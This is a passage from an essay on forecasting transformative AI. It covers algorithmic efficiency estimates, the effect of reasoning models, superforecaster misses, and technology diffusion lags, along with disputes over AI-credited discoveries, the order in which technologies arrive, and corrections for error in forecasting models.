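| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | — | 25 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× | 15 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison | 10× | 2× to 400× | 12 months |
| Ho's guess | 10× | 2× to 50× | 12 months |
| MIRI | 60× | — | 7 months |

The estimates don't all measure the same thing. Matching an ability that another developer has already demonstrated is easier than reaching it first, for example because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one. The estimates also rest on little data. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that implies that training becomes 5¹², or about 244 million, times more efficient in a year.

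Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to work out which inventions had made training more efficient. They changed the features of a small model one at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same score. Most features made little difference, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain. Extrapolating to models of 2023 size, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. Two changes made up 88% of this on a logarithmic scale. The larger was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data.

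The transformer's advantage grew with scale. Ho reports that it was 6.3 times as efficient as the older network at one level of compute, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as much. A method invented in 2017 may therefore have kept producing gains for years as companies built bigger models, and those gains would look like steady progress in the data. If so, a smooth trend in efficiency can depend on one or two breakthroughs, and it may stall if compute stops growing and nobody finds another. But Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude in compute, and Ho thinks better training data explains much of the improvement.

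### The surprise of reasoning models

Some methods change the trend itself, so counting them as a one-off gain in efficiency understates their effect. The clearest recent case is the reasoning model, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024. Developers give a language model problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes out long chains of reasoning, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The finished model also spends longer on a question before it replies.

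Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the gain from reasoning training in terms of training compute. Ho and Arden Berg plotted test scores against training compute for OpenAI's earlier models, then used the plot to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On a test of advanced science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across several tests and pairs of models, the results ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of 10. At the rates of progress in the table, reasoning training delivered between seven months and two years of ordinary progress at once. It probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

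Part of that gain comes from longer thinking, which a company pays for every time someone asks a question. Ho and Berg attribute roughly half of the improvement to training and half to longer thinking. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, puts the share from longer thinking at more than two thirds. The gain was also uneven, with essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the tests that Epoch AI checked.

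Progress was faster after the jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and the reasoning line rose two to three times as fast. Grace noticed a similar pattern in older technologies, where jumps often came with a change in the growth rate. The fourth measure, a programming test with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

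Reasoning training may not fully explain the speedup. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024. A LessWrong post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, puts it in February or March and points out that several models on the faster trend didn't use reasoning training. The data may be too sparse to date the change to within a few months, or something else may have started it.

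### What forecasters expected

Few forecasters expected this progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The 2.3% comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022, with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The figure appears in the full study, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The experts did slightly better, at 8.6%. The participants made these forecasts before ChatGPT existed and about two years before o1. In a bet that Paul Christiano described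 in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was betting on faster progress, gave a probability of only 16%.

An event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries, so one such event doesn't prove that the forecast was bad. But the tournament also included questions about three other tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and AI beat expectations on all of them. Across the four questions, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and experts assigned 24.6%. These misses aren't independent, because a better language model would do better on every test.

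The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was about 10,000. Kahn and Wiener's predictions from 1967 show the same contrast between computing and other fields. In the tournament, extending current trends was more accurate than the individual forecasters. The Olympiad result is therefore a reason to allow for unforeseen methods in AI, but the tournament as a whole gives little reason to expect surprises of the same size in other fields.

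Reasoning models then moved forecasts in both directions. Early in 2025, many people in the industry began to expect AGI within a few years. According to Wiblin, the Metaculus date for a general AI system was July 2031 at the start of that year, but by January 2026 it was more than two years later, in November 2033. People had hoped that practice on checkable problems would also make models good at messier tasks, such as organizing an event, but it mostly didn't. Companies also couldn't keep multiplying thinking time without far more chips.

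So far the expected slowdown hasn't appeared in Epoch AI's combined index of abilities. o1 scored about 143 in December 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September 2026. That is a rise of about 13 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The forecasters of 2025 may have been wrong to expect slower progress overall, even if they were right that this method alone would reach limits.

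### Whether AI needs another new method

People who think AI needs a further breakthrough often cite how poorly language models learn on the job. A new employee gets much better over the first few months, while a language model soon stops improving. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers this a major obstacle, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks language models are a dead end. If they are right, forecasts that extend today's trends are too early, unless someone finds the missing method in time.

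As Kwa points out, though, AI companies have repeatedly found something new to scale up. They began by training models to predict text, then used human feedback to make them more helpful, and then turned to reasoning. The returns on each fell, but by then the next was under way. This makes Wiblin doubt his own explanation for why progress should slow. However, there have been only three or four such successes, and they came while spending was rising extremely fast.

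Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that trends are useful for forecasting progress on tasks AI can already do a little, but misleading for tasks it can't yet do at all. He reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do that omits question answering, programming and mathematics. He starts instead from the human brain. A brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so learning to think like an adult takes around 10²⁴ operations. AI companies already have that much compute, but they don't have a learning method as good as the brain's.

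Evolution found a method for producing human intelligence using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, and AI developers may have used as many as 10³⁰ in total so far. Erdil assumes that the number of operations needed to find such a method is equally likely to fall within any of the fifteen factors of ten between these figures. If developers' total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those factors, which gives a 20% chance of finding the method. He halves this to 10% in case his model is wrong, then argues that the true chance is significantly higher because companies can make up for a worse method with more compute.

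The answer depends heavily on the upper limit, which is very loose. If 10³⁵ operations were certain to be enough, the same reasoning would give 60%. Still, the calculation directly allows for a method that nobody has invented, while extending a trend line does so only indirectly.

### Copying a brain

Another route to machine intelligence is whole-brain emulation. Researchers would preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace every neuron and connection. They would simulate how signals pass between the neurons. If the simulation behaved like the original person, its operators could run it faster than a living brain and make thousands of copies. Emulated scientists could improve the hardware and software they ran on, which would start Good's feedback loop even if nobody knew how to design an intelligent machine.

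Having many copies might help less than expected. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that the difficulty of dividing work and combining the results could hold back even millions of virtual researchers. He was writing about AI, but the point applies equally to emulated people.

Researchers are a long way from mapping a whole human brain. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986. A map of an adult fruit fly's roughly 139,000 neurons followed in October 2024, and in April 2025 a consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain. The data for a similar-sized piece of human brain took up 1,400 terabytes. A whole human brain is roughly 1.2 million times as large, so mapping it at the same level of detail would need about 1.7 billion terabytes.

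Past growth in the size of brain maps is a poor guide to when a human brain will be mapped, because it has been uneven. From the worm to the adult fly, the number of neurons in the largest complete map doubled about every four years. At that rate, a map of a human brain, with 86 billion neurons, is more than eighty years away. But a fly larva mapped in 2023 had about 3,000 neurons, and the adult fly map nineteen months later was 46 times as large. Software already does most of the work of tracing neurons, and better AI would probably speed it up.

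Emulation also needs more than a map, which shows which neurons connect but not fully how strongly they affect each other or how the connections change with learning. Scientists have had the worm's wiring for forty years and still can't simulate all of its behaviour. Emulation therefore looks unlikely to come before transformative AI on all but the longest forecasts, unless someone finds a much easier way to measure what living neurons do.

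### Improving human intelligence

Genetic selection is possible now, but its effects take a generation. A couple has several embryos created by IVF, a company estimates from each embryo's DNA how the child might score on an intelligence test, and the couple chooses the highest. By 2025 American companies were selling this service. The average gain in IQ points is roughly

m × 15 × √(R² / 2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, R² is the share of IQ differences between people that the genetic score predicts, and m is how many standard deviations the best embryo is above the average. The formula divides by two because siblings differ less genetically than strangers do. With ten embryos, m is about 1.5, so a score that predicts 5% of the differences gives a gain of three to four IQ points.

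That would make an IQ above 145 a little more than twice as common among the selected children. If 1% of parents took part, the number of people at that level would rise by just over 1%. A child conceived in 2027 wouldn't be a 25-year-old researcher until about 2053, after even the experts' median date for AGI. Biologists have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, and if this worked in humans, laboratories could select over several generations before a birth. The gain might then be much larger, but the children would still need about 25 years to become researchers.

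Kokotajlo suggested that genetic changes would help most with research that depends on "genius" and less with research that depends on money. AI research now depends heavily on money because testing an idea often takes a lot of compute. A few exceptional people might still matter if progress requires a new idea like the transformer.

Drugs would work much sooner, since they act on people who are already researchers. Current drugs, such as modafinil, mainly keep people awake and attentive. Kokotajlo knew of no field in which they had substantially sped up progress, though he thought a treatment that prolonged a scientist's best years might. If a better drug made every AI researcher 20% more productive, and the exponent on labour in Kwa's equation were 0.5, software would improve about 10% faster. Even if only software mattered, an event ten years away would then arrive less than a year sooner,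 and developing and testing a new drug often takes about ten years.

AI tools may already do more than that. According to Globaïa, METR estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled, although METR also warned that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. A drug or a new generation of gifted researchers would have to make a difference on top of that speedup.

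Brain-computer interfaces read signals from electrodes in or near the brain, and some can also send signals back. Neuralink had 21 people in its trials by January 2026, most of whom were paralyzed and used the implant to control a computer. In 2023, two research groups worked with people who could no longer talk and decoded their attempted speech at 60 to 80 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation. That is a huge improvement for these patients, but a healthy researcher already has a faster connection to a computer through speech, a keyboard and a screen.

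To make a healthy person more intelligent, an implant would have to improve thinking or add something like extra memory, and nobody knows which signals would do that. If someone found out, the effect could come within years, because adults could use the device as soon as surgeons could fit it safely. Of the ways to raise human intelligence, implants are therefore the most likely to produce a sudden surprise, but their benefits are also the hardest to estimate.

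## Which technology arrives first, and what the order changes

A brain implant that made researchers cleverer would affect AI only if enough of them had it before transformative AI arrived. Fusion plants, orbital data centres and new kinds of chip would also need time to spread after the first one worked. If this delay, called the diffusion lag, lasts beyond the arrival of transformative AI, the breakthrough comes too late to change the date.

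### How long technologies take to spread

Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh, who worked on Shell's long-term scenarios, examined the fastest past deployments of new energy technologies for a 2009 article in *Nature*. Even when deployment went well, a technology took about thirty years to grow from its first pilot plants to 1% of the world's energy supply. Output grew by an average of 26% a year over that time, according to a colleague's summary, Shell's *Growing pains* (2009). At that rate, output doubles every three years and grows about a thousandfold in thirty, so the technologies took this long mainly because they started so small. Beyond 1%, growth changed from exponential to linear.

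Shell sells oil and gas, which gives it an interest in slow transitions, but other estimates are similar or longer. Scientific American's *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades* estimates that a new energy source takes 50 to 75 years to win a large share of the market. A study described on the website Resilience found that a technology takes at least 30 to 40 years to get from discovery to significant use. German solar power took 55 years from 1954 to reach a fifth of its 2015 capacity.

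The longest estimates rest on few independent cases. Carbon Commentary's *The time needed for Energy Transitions* (2016) objects that the fifty-year view comes almost entirely from one historian, Vaclav Smil. The Scientific American article concedes that three past transitions can't determine the pace of the next one, and that a breakthrough in cheap nuclear power or storage could speed it up.

Sovacool (2021) counts at least five fast transitions in the machines that use energy, a claim he first published in 2016. Grubler et al. (2016) replied that a technology can take over sales long before it takes over use. When regulation introduced catalytic converters, which clean car exhaust, every new American car had one in less than a year. But old cars stayed on the road, so converters took ten years to reach 80% of the fleet and twenty to reach 98%. In Brazil, cars that can run on either petrol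 or ethanol made up 90% of new sales by 2009. A year later they were 40% of registered cars, and ethanol supplied 18% of the energy used in road transport.

A better chip could spread quickly because AI companies add hardware so fast. If total compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as in Kwa's model, more than 60% of the compute in use at the end of any year is less than a year old. A chip that took over all new orders would therefore supply most of the world's AI compute within about a year. Making enough of these chips would be harder, since a new chip factory takes years to build.

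An energy technology could also matter to AI before it reached 1% of world supply. The world uses energy at an average rate of roughly 20 terawatts, so 1% is about 200 gigawatts, twice what American AI data centres may need by 2030. On Kramer and Haigh's curve, a technology would reach 5 gigawatts, enough for a few very large data centres, about fourteen years after its pilot plants. If the first fusion plant opened in 2032, fusion would reach 5 gigawatts in about 2046.

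### How much time is left

Suppose a particular breakthrough has a 2% chance of happening each year and then takes ten years to spread. If transformative AI arrives in T years and the lag is L years, the breakthrough has to happen within the next T − L years. The chance of that is

1 − 0.98^(T − L)

or zero if L is at least as long as T. If AI comes in 5 years, the breakthrough cannot matter. If AI comes in 25 years, there are fifteen years in which it could happen, and the chance is 26%. Halving the lag to five years raises that chance to 33%, but the chance for AI in 5 years is still zero.

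| Lag | AI in 5 years | AI in 10 years | AI in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 years | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| 5 years | 0% | 10% | 33% |
| 1 year | 8% | 17% | 38% |

These are the chances that a technology spreads before transformative AI arrives, which it could do without affecting the arrival date. For example, a power plant that opened a month before transformative AI would count as a success in this table but make no difference to AI research.

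The time breakthroughs take to spread also varies. If one in ten spread in a year and the rest took ten years, the chance that a given breakthrough would arrive and spread before transformative AI 5 years away would be about 0.8%. That is small, but with hundreds of possible breakthroughs, a few could spread in time.

Forecasters who are unsure when AI will arrive should run the calculation for each possible date and average the results. If AI is equally likely to come in 5 years or in 25, the chance with a ten-year lag is 13%. Using the average of 15 years gives 10%, because it leaves out the extra time available if AI comes late. The difference would be larger for a range as wide as Eli Lifland's, which extends past 2085.

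The calculation leaves out breakthroughs that have already happened. With a ten-year lag, technologies that spread between 2026 and 2031 came from breakthroughs made between 2016 and 2021. A forecaster who expects transformative AI by 2031 can look for these in pilot plants and company accounts. On short timelines, slow-spreading technologies are therefore unlikely to surprise forecasters much, because most of those that could arrive in time already exist. Forecasters may still misjudge how fast they will spread.

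### Breakthroughs that act before they spread

Software advances can have an effect within months because they need no new hardware. Four months after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one that anyone could download. A new training method could therefore affect even a forecast for 2028.

A weapon can change the world even when only a few exist. The United States had exploded only three nuclear devices by the end of the Second World War. A comparable weapon could change which country leads in AI, or whether its chip factories survive a war. Most new weapons matter much less. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a Situational Awareness essay arguing for American leadership in AI, acknowledges that a country can fall behind in one or two ordinary military technologies and make up for it elsewhere. It makes an exception for superintelligence,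 which could produce decades of military progress very quickly.

News of a breakthrough can redirect money or policy before anyone has a working product. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had found an enzyme system that might lead to a new way of editing genes. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reported that shares in gene-editing companies fell soon afterwards, although nobody yet knew what the system did. Investors could react the same way to a promising fusion result or a new chip, moving money into or out of AI years before the technology was ready. This can happen even if the breakthrough turns out to be a mistake.

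### When AI makes the breakthroughs

The calculation so far treats breakthroughs as independent of AI. But AI systems now contribute to research in other fields, which could make breakthroughs more frequent.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematics problems with a $1 million prize each. The problem is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can ever break down by predicting an infinite speed. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours. A hundred of them started with simpler equations that leave out friction within the fluid, and found a breakdown after about 50 hours. OpenAI then turned to the full problem, and the agents found that a smooth push from outside could make a vortex tighten without limit. The company estimated that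 the same work would have cost a customer $15 million.

OpenAI checked the proof with Lean, a program that tests whether each step follows from earlier ones, which is strong evidence that the reasoning is valid. People still have to confirm that the statement given to Lean is the one mathematicians wanted to settle, and Lean can't show where the ideas came from.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster raised that question. He and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic researcher working in a personal capacity, had been developing their own solution with several AI models, and had put all their drafts into OpenAI's Codex tool. Buckmaster said OpenAI told him that its model did not look up user data, but didn't answer when he asked about training. Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* reports that he suggested the company increased its efforts after hearing that a team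 with an Anthropic member was close. It also reports that he claimed an OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, offered him a solo paper that would leave out Alpöge's name. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that Bubeck denies asking for that and that OpenAI denies any tie to the pair's research.

The enzyme announcement led to a similar dispute. About 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They picked 20 to study more closely, and one agent noticed short, repeating pieces of DNA beside one of the genes. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic says that people gave the initial instructions and did all the laboratory work (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic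 unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the finding "preliminary". Other scientists have not yet reviewed it, and nobody has shown that the system can edit genes.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist in Copenhagen, then said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had found the pattern more than a year earlier. The team hadn't published but had shared its main findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists can't see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

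These disputes matter to forecasts as well as to the scientists. If the agents worked alone, AI can find things that specialists have missed, but if they drew on unpublished work, the discovery was already under way. If Mestre's account of the enzyme case is right, people made the discovery first and AI sped up only the announcement. Buckmaster and Alpöge had no finished solution to the full problem when OpenAI announced its own, but they may have been close, so the agents could have saved years or only months. The pair also relied on AI, so it contributed no matter who gets the credit.

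A less disputed example came in August, when Anthropic said Claude had designed proteins that attach to chosen target molecules. Many drugs work this way. The designs succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. Anthropic reported the results, but two outside laboratories did the tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

All three results are early-stage research. A protein that sticks to its target still has to go through years of drug trials, and a proof about fluids doesn't in itself improve aircraft. Checking results also takes time. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, signed a letter criticizing AI companies for putting speed ahead of verification, credit and shared understanding. Other researchers can't easily build on a result they don't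 understand, so discoveries may accumulate faster than anyone can use them.

Progress in AI therefore raises the yearly chance of a breakthrough but leaves less time for one to spread before transformative AI arrives. Suppose it doubles the yearly chance from 2% to 4% but brings transformative AI forward from 25 years away to 15. If a breakthrough takes ten years to spread, the time in which one can happen shrinks from fifteen years to five, and the chance that one spreads in time falls from 26% to 18%. The yearly chance would have to triple, to about 6%, to keep the overall chance at about 26%.

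If AI also halved the lag to five years, the chance would rise to about a third. The effect depends on whether AI speeds up building and testing as much as it speeds up discovery. To find out, Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, specifying the number of AI workers, their speed and the machines they control, and estimating how long they would need. The estimates would probably differ widely between technologies, since AI can check software in seconds, while a fusion reactor has to run for years to show how well its walls last.

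*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a scenario in which AI compresses a century of discoveries into a decade. If everything from 1925 to 2025 had happened ten times faster, the six years between the discovery of fission and the first atomic bomb would have shrunk to about seven months, and governments would have had only that long to decide what to do about nuclear weapons. Most breakthroughs in such a decade would result from advanced AI, so they could not have changed when AI arrived, but they could still arrive in a dangerous order.

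### Superintelligence before or after nanotechnology

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology. He was referring to molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build products with atomic precision. People could use it to make terrible weapons, and he thought it threatened the long-term survival of intelligent life on Earth.

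Bostrom argued that somebody will probably build superintelligence eventually if it is possible, so humanity will have to face its risks at some point. A superintelligence that turned out well could then protect people against nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not protect them against a superintelligence. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both. He concluded that the safest course seemed to be to build superintelligence, "with great care, as soon as possible".

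Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and nanotechnology has a 10% chance (both numbers are invented). If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, the total risk is 10% plus 20% of the remaining 90%, or 28%. It is therefore better for superintelligence to come first, even though it is the more dangerous technology in this example. The calculation uses the order of arrival but not the dates. If an unexpected discovery brought nanotechnology forward to 2035 and superintelligence still arrived in 2040, a forecast of 2040 for superintelligence would be correct, but the total risk would have risen by eight percentage points.

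The argument's weak point is its assumption that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Extra years would give researchers more time to learn how to make it safe, which Bostrom later accepted as a strong reason for delay. In the example, waiting lowers the total risk if it cuts the risk from superintelligence from 20% to below about 11%. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) finds the same trade-off for a wider set of dangers, including synthetic biology. Delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is large compared with all the others combined, and to raise it otherwise. Nobody has reliable figures for any of these risks, so people can use the argument to see what they need to estimate, but not yet to decide what to do.

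It may also be impossible to choose the order. Weaker AI systems already help with biology, though Bostrom compares superintelligence with other technologies as if they arrived separately. The skills needed to design a useful protein could help someone design a harmful one long before any machine is superintelligent. Speeding up AI in general could therefore bring dangerous biotechnology sooner too, leaving the order unchanged.

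One response is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that improve safety, such as vaccines that laboratories can produce quickly. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term for this strategy to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, takes a similar approach in *Preparing for Launch*, which looks for the right sequence of technologies and asks for public investment in those that favour defence. Such a policy works best on technologies people can foresee, because an unexpected discovery like fission would disrupt the sequence before anyone could adjust the funding.

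The order of breakthroughs within computing could also matter. If someone invents a much better learning method while chips are scarce, AI companies can run only a limited number of the new systems until they buy more hardware. If a chip with ten times the compute per dollar is already widespread, they could run about ten times as many from the start. Researchers call unused capacity of this kind a "hardware overhang". The learning method might arrive in the same year either way, but governments and safety researchers would have less time to react if the chips were already in place.

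### Which changes AI brings first

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (December 2025) argues that people preparing for advanced AI should study the order of the changes AI brings as carefully as the dates, because early changes affect who has power and what tools people have when later ones arrive. The paper illustrates this with three possible paths.

On the "silent intelligence explosion" path, AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid self-improvement. AGI then arrives in a world much like today's, as Kokotajlo thought people assume by default. The most useful preparations would be developing ways to automate safety research and perhaps agreeing to slow down at the critical moment. Planning for other changes could mostly wait, since superintelligent systems would be available to help.

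On the "turbocharged economy" path, AI systems take on increasingly large tasks and speed up growth across many industries. Research accelerates everywhere but still needs people, as Anthropic's enzyme project needed people in the laboratory. Society has to absorb many new technologies, new fortunes and large-scale unemployment before an intelligence explosion begins. By then people may have learned how to manage AI agents roughly as capable as they are, but different groups may be in power and governments may be struggling to keep up. Preparing for this path would include making laws for such agents and finding ways to stop power from concentrating.

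In the "epistemics first" path, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. It becomes part of the platforms they already use, and anyone who uses the right systems understands the situation better than anybody can today. Large groups might then agree on plans that now look far too ambitious. The same systems could also mislead people on a huge scale, so Forethought suggests working on ways to measure how trustworthy they are.

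An unexpected breakthrough could push the world from one path towards another. For example, cheap robots would favour the turbocharged economy, and a new learning method that suddenly made AI much better at AI research would favour the silent explosion.

Early changes could also make later ones harder to handle. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023) argues that AI could cause upheaval just by matching human experts, because its owners could copy it into billions of workers. That upheaval could damage the institutions people would rely on to manage superintelligence. On this view, an economic boom before the intelligence explosion might leave governments less prepared than they would be without one.

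Critics might object that AI will improve too quickly for any of this to matter. If only a year or two separates useful AI agents from superintelligence, companies won't have time to develop and spread other world-changing technologies, and it would make sense to prepare for the silent explosion. Forethought notes that someone might also prepare for it because few other people would be paying attention in such a world, so each person's work would count for more.

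Forethought finds neither reason very convincing. It thinks today's systems already seem close to being able to power important changes, and that large jumps in technology are rare, so systems short of AGI should be able to change a great deal. It adds that although diffusion takes time, people can take up a technology quickly once it is good enough. On the value of each person's work, Forethought thinks the other paths also offer good opportunities, and that in practice people are often poorly placed to help in a silent explosion. It is more confident that the order matters than about which order is likely.

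The rarity of sudden jumps is weaker evidence for slow change than it seems, because steady progress can also be very fast. In Kokotajlo's forecast, steady growth alone produces an Automated Coder in under two years. By contrast, after every new car in America had a catalytic converter, it took ten years for most cars on the road to have one.

The diffusion evidence suggests that the three paths need different amounts of time. A turbocharged economy needs factories, power stations and robots, and firms have to reorganize around them. Better tools for finding information and making decisions are mostly software, so they can reach people through phones and computers they already have, though institutions may take much longer to trust them. If transformative AI arrives around 2030, the epistemic changes could still come before it, but most of the physical ones would probably come after.

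## Putting a probability on breakthroughs nobody has listed

The 2% yearly chance of a breakthrough used above is made up. To allow for inventions nobody has thought of, a forecaster has to estimate something else, such as how often forecasting models are wrong or how often past breakthroughs were unlike anything before them.

### The chance that the model is wrong

An expert who calculates the probability of an event is really giving its probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that anyone who uses the result should also allow for a flaw. If X is the event and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

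P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true.

"Probing the Improbable" is mainly about very unlikely catastrophes, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

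AI forecasts are less extreme. As an illustration, suppose a model gives a 60% chance of transformative AI by some date. A forecaster thinks the model has an 80% chance of being sound, and that the chance of transformative AI by then is 30% if it isn't. The forecast becomes

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 54%

With a 20% chance that the model is wrong, the answer in the example could be anywhere from 48% to 68%, depending on P(X|not A). Ord and colleagues say this correction hardly matters when the original probability is moderate, since it might only turn 10% into 10.001%, but that assumes a flaw is very unlikely.

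That number is the weak point of the method, because it is hard to say when AI will arrive if all one knows is that a model is wrong. The answer depends on what the mistake is. Overlooking a coming shortage of chips makes the forecast date too early, while overlooking a better learning method makes it too late. This doesn't matter much for a one-in-a-billion risk, since almost any alternative figure is higher, but the correction to a 60% forecast could go either way.

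Ord and colleagues treat P(A) as the product of three chances: that the underlying theory is adequate, that the model is adequate if the theory is, and that the calculations are correct. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many purposes, but not for the orbits of electrons. If the three chances were 90%, 90% and 99%, for example, P(A) would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 80%. An unforeseen technology would usually make the model inadequate, even if the theory and the calculations were right.

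Past error rates help estimate the chance that a forecast is seriously flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. They treat this as a lower bound on serious flaws because many flawed papers are never retracted. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, and audits of working spreadsheets found error rates of around 88%. Most of these errors are probably small. But a model of a technology that doesn't exist yet is harder to check than a medical trial, so a 20% chance of a serious flaw doesn't seem excessive.

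In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to match a company's best programmers while working much faster and in many copies. The model gave January 2027 when each parameter was set to its middle value. Its replacement, published that December, gave December 2031. Only about one of the five years came from new estimates of the parameters, most of which govern the trend in time horizons. About two came from expecting less help from AI before it reached that level, one from slower growth in compute and staff, and one from counting the compute that experiments need. The group also found that it had unknowingly assumed software progress doesn't get harder over time, and that the old model had a bug in how it estimated AI's contribution. A forecaster who varied only the old model's parameters would have missed most of these problems.

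Using several models helps if their errors are independent. If three models each have a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is then 0.2³, or 0.8%. But one outside breakthrough could disrupt all three of the AI Futures Project's trends, so the chance that they fail together may be closer to 20%.

### Adjusting the result by hand

The AI Futures Project's forecasters adjust their model's results by judgement, rather than using the formula, to get an "all-things-considered" forecast of what will happen. In December 2025, the model with Eli Lifland's parameters gave a median date of late 2030 for an Automated Coder. Lifland moved it to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown limitations and mistakes in the model, and partly because training data might run short. He also moved the date by which an Automated Coder was 90% likely from 2062 to 2085.

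Lifland had corrected the earlier model in the same way, moving its median for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, and he later thought the corrected date looked more accurate. This is some evidence that his corrections help, although he was judging by his own newer forecast, not by when a superhuman coder actually arrived. He thought the new model needed less correction for unknown mistakes because the group had tested it more thoroughly.

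Daniel Kokotajlo used the same model with his own parameters and left his median unchanged. He widened his range at both ends, giving about a 9% chance of drastic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI still wouldn't exist in 2050. He felt intuitively that the Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away, but he trusted the model more.

The direction of an adjustment can also depend on the milestone. In January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's, but his median for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task was a year and a half earlier. The model leaves out AI's effects on chip research and the rest of the economy, which he expected to speed up the later stages. He could identify these omissions and work out the direction of their effect,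 but he based his correction for unknown mistakes only on his experience that the previous model had predicted progress that was too fast.

A computational physicist who went through the code of the April 2025 model made a more basic criticism. In one version of the model, each doubling of AI's time horizon took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 4.5 months. The total time for an unlimited number of doublings is then

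4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

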